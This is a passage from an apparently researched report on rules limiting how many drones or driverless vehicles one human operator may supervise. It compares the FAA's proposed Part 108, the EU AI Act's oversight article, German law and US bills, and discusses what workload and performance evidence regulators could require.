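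A fixed limit also goes out of date. Operators of Seoul's delivery robots went from supervising two or three robots each to more than 20 as interventions became rarer. With a legal limit of three, the company running the robots could not have saved on operators by improving its software. Regulators can raise a limit, but they need evidence to decide how far.

### As many as a person can safely manage

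The FAA's proposed Part 108 would not fix the number of drones one person may supervise. It covers flights beyond visual line of sight, where nobody on the ground keeps the drone in view. Under the current rules, most commercial drones need an individual waiver for such flights, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*.

According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, companies with larger or riskier operations would have an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case.

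*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) summarises a proposed rule that would bar companies from assigning a coordinator more aircraft than they can safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions". Companies that fly under a permit, the simpler of the two kinds of authorisation, would also have a limit on fleet size. That limit would apply to the whole company, so it would not determine how many drones each coordinator may supervise.

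The permitted number of drones depends on which emergencies the company has to plan for, so the meaning of the word "emergency" could make a very large difference. If one of a coordinator's 40 drones has a failing battery, the other 39 may need no attention. If a storm forces the coordinator to choose a landing place for every drone, at 30 seconds each, the last one waits almost 20 minutes.

The Department of Transportation calls the proposal "performance-based", but the limit, as Nilsson summarizes it, does not specify what performance would show that one person can safely supervise a given number of aircraft. Nilsson mentions standards that the FAA would approve. Beglau, who helped write the rule, described a checklist that the FAA had drawn up from research. The FAA had looked at how people and software handle emergencies, how they share information, and how closely a person has to monitor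 each aircraft. The answers the FAA accepts to these questions will determine how strict the rule is.

Some experts also find the draft inconsistent about supervision, according to Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*. In some situations the draft would let one supervisor oversee a fleet of highly automated drones with only broad control, while in others it is more restrictive.

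The rule is not yet final, and the limit for coordinators may have changed since the FAA published its proposal in August 2025. The FAA sent the final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, but its contents were not public at that point (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still going on as of 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

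### Limits hidden in other rules

Part 108's right-of-way rules could also change how many drones one person can supervise. Under the proposal, drones would automatically detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. In a January 2026 notice titled *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, the FAA asked for more comments on position-broadcasting equipment. Ryan reports that the agency also reopened the question of right of way. A later government audit found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

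Watching for crewed aircraft accounted for about half of the Wing pilots' eye fixations. If equipment did this reliably, a coordinator could give more attention to weather and faulty drones, or might have too little to do.

Under traditional instrument flight rules, air traffic controllers give pilots instructions by voice, which in practice means one pilot for each aircraft. Even a generous limit on the number of aircraft per pilot would be of little use to a company whose pilots had to answer every radio call themselves. A subgroup of the m:N Working Group identified the reliance on voice as a major obstacle to supervising several aircraft in controlled airspace. It proposed flying by rules that rely on technology instead of voice, setting aside pre-approved areas near airports, or switching to one pilot per aircraft when necessary.

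### Requiring that oversight be effective

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and override it or bring it to a safe stop. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

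This describes a good operator's job quite well, but it specifies neither a number of vehicles nor a time limit. An operator might be able to do everything on the list for any one of 50 vehicles, but not for three of them at once.

Article 14 also does not apply directly to driverless cars or drones. The EU's existing laws on vehicle approval and aviation cover them instead, and the Act requires the European Commission to take Article 14 into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. The Act does not cover systems built and used only for military purposes.

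The EU AI Act's original timetable applied Article 14, on human oversight, to listed uses such as recruitment from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The rules the Commission eventually writes into vehicle law matter more to a robotaxi company than either timetable.

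Germany's Road Traffic Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. Since 2021, it has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas under the "technical supervision" of a person who can be elsewhere. When a vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre, switches the driving system off if necessary, and contacts the passengers if the vehicle has stopped.

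German law requires the vehicle to detect when it is reaching its limits, request help early enough, and refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. A supervisor can therefore look after several vehicles without watching any of them continuously. This works only if the vehicle assesses situations correctly, as the school bus incident in Austin showed.

European drone regulators come closer to basing the limit on the work the operator actually does. Hately said that the limit for each operation depends on the expected workload, including contingencies, and that the company has to convince the regulator with a risk assessment. One person typically supervised four drones, and some operators had reached ten on flights beyond visual line of sight.

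A capability requirement can cover problems that a maximum ratio misses. A company with a confusing display would have to fix it, even if each operator supervised only two vehicles. Giving an operator too little to do could also violate the requirement. The regulators at the July 2025 meeting agreed that people who supervise highly automated aircraft need regular tasks to maintain their situation awareness, and that this affects how many aircraft each person should supervise.

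Companies can easily claim to comply with such rules, because a stop button and a training course may satisfy the wording without giving anyone time to use the button. For example, *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. The paper's requirements for safety-critical AI include a human with the authority to override the system, but that authority is of little use with 200 aircraft unless the person knows which one to override.

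It could even make the operator's position worse after an accident. The regulators discussed how to avoid making the operator a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. If a company can say on paper that its operators were able to intervene, it may be tempted to blame an operator who failed to do so.

### Requiring proof

The NASA-sponsored m:N Working Group has the most developed ideas about what a company could offer as proof. In its name, m is the number of operators and N is the number of aircraft. By February 2026 it had become the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group, according to DroneLife's *NASA Working Group Targets Autonomous Multi-Aircraft UAS Operations* (2026). The group cannot make rules, but it writes papers for the FAA and standards organisations.

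One of its subgroups wanted to extend m:N to m:E:N, where E stands for exceptions, the events that require a person to act. It had sorted exceptions by seven characteristics and planned to use a Monte Carlo simulation to study how they accumulate. A computer would draw the times and types of exceptions at random for thousands of simulated shifts and record how long each aircraft had to wait. In July 2025 the subgroup was still preparing the inputs, including how likely each exception is. According to DroneLife, it is building these tools for use before FAA certification.

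Such a simulation could help a company compare 10 drones per operator with 20 before anyone flies them. Its weak point is the list of exceptions. If it treated them as independent, its results would be too optimistic, like those of the fan-out formula. Members of the working group named several causes that can affect many aircraft at once, including hacking and the loss of satellite navigation. Researchers would also have to measure how long real operators take to notice and resolve each kind of problem, because the simulation needs those times as inputs.

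Besides workload and situation awareness, a second subgroup's draft paper covered measures of how well the whole operation is working, with diagrams to help evaluators choose among these measures. In another discussion, members suggested considering the quality of an operator's solution as well as any delay, and asked who should judge the quality. DroneLife lists a newer subgroup that is developing measures of workload, performance and safety.

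A regulator would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that operators respond in time to at least 99% of exceptions. If the true rate were exactly 99%, the chance of n timely responses in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299, so the company would need 299 timely responses in a row. For a standard of 99.9%, it would need 2,995.

An operator who faces two exceptions an hour would need about 150 hours of work to encounter 299 of them and about 1,500 hours to encounter 2,995. A company could collect that many responses to common problems, especially in a simulator that produces the problems faster, but the responses would have to come from many operators. Normal service could not produce enough cases of an emergency that happens once a year.

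A performance rule allows a company to earn the right to give each operator more vehicles by improving its displays or software. It also covers failures that a workload score can miss, such as the weather report that most of Wing's pilots overlooked at first. Its main weakness is that the results depend heavily on the choice of test. Operators who know they are being tested may be more alert than they are in the seventh hour of a shift. The company usually runs the simulator and keeps the data, so the regulator would need access to both.

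### Bills in the US Congress

The United States has no federal standards on remote assistance for robotaxis, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes in its report on the seven companies. On 31 March 2026, Markey announced that he would soon introduce a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, how long messages take to reach them and what qualifications they need. The bill would also require "robust reporting", according to a press release from his office (2026). He does not appear to have introduced it by early December.

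Of the announced requirements, only the reporting would provide evidence of performance. An operator in the right country with a licence and a fast connection could still receive more requests than they can answer. The announcement mentions neither the number of vehicles per person nor workload, though the reporting requirements could cover both.

Markey has also introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would require companies to report miles driven, unplanned stops and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Representative Kevin Mullin had already introduced it in the House in July 2025. Unplanned stops per mile would be a useful measure of how well the cars and their operators work together. But the data would not distinguish stops caused by traffic from those caused by an overloaded control centre unless companies also reported how long the car waited for an operator to respond.

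Mullin has since proposed national standards to keep driverless vehicles from obstructing emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* reports that a transport bill would also create the first federal framework for driverless trucks.

### What companies would have to measure

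| Rule | Status | What the company has to count or record | Attention or workload data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limit for small drones | In force, with waivers | Drones per pilot | None |
| China's robotaxi ratio | Trial guidance from 2023 | Cars per remote operator | None |
| Proposed Part 108 | Final version under review | Flights, staff assigned to each, malfunctions | None in the FAA's summary |
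| European drone approvals | In use | A risk assessment for each operation | Expected workload |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Not directly applicable to cars or drones | Nothing specific to the number of vehicles | None |
| German Road Traffic Act | In force | Times of approved manoeuvres, network delay, commands sent to the vehicle | None |
| AV Safety Data Act | Introduced in Congress | Miles, unplanned stops, injuries | None |

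The German list includes information that the American companies refused to give Markey. Owners must record when and how often a supervisor approves a manoeuvre, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority can request the data. The authority could then calculate how often vehicles need help, but the list does not include how long each request went unanswered.

The proposed American drone rule could also produce evidence about workload, even though the FAA's summary does not mention it. Companies would record the time and duration of each flight and the names of the staff assigned to it. An inspector could use these records to work out how many drones a coordinator had in the air at any moment. Companies would also report unplanned landings, loss of control and malfunctions that send a drone into an unauthorised area. Comparing the flight records with these reports would show whether such events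 become more common as coordinators get more drones, although worse weather or less experienced staff during busy periods might also explain an increase.

None of these rules requires eye tracking, a workload questionnaire or a test of situation awareness. European drone approvals come closest because they take expected workload into account, but a company could forecast that workload with a task model like the one that overestimated the Wing pilots' workload threefold. A regulator could check the forecast without putting sensors on operators by requiring companies to log when each problem began, when the operator first responded and when the problem ended.
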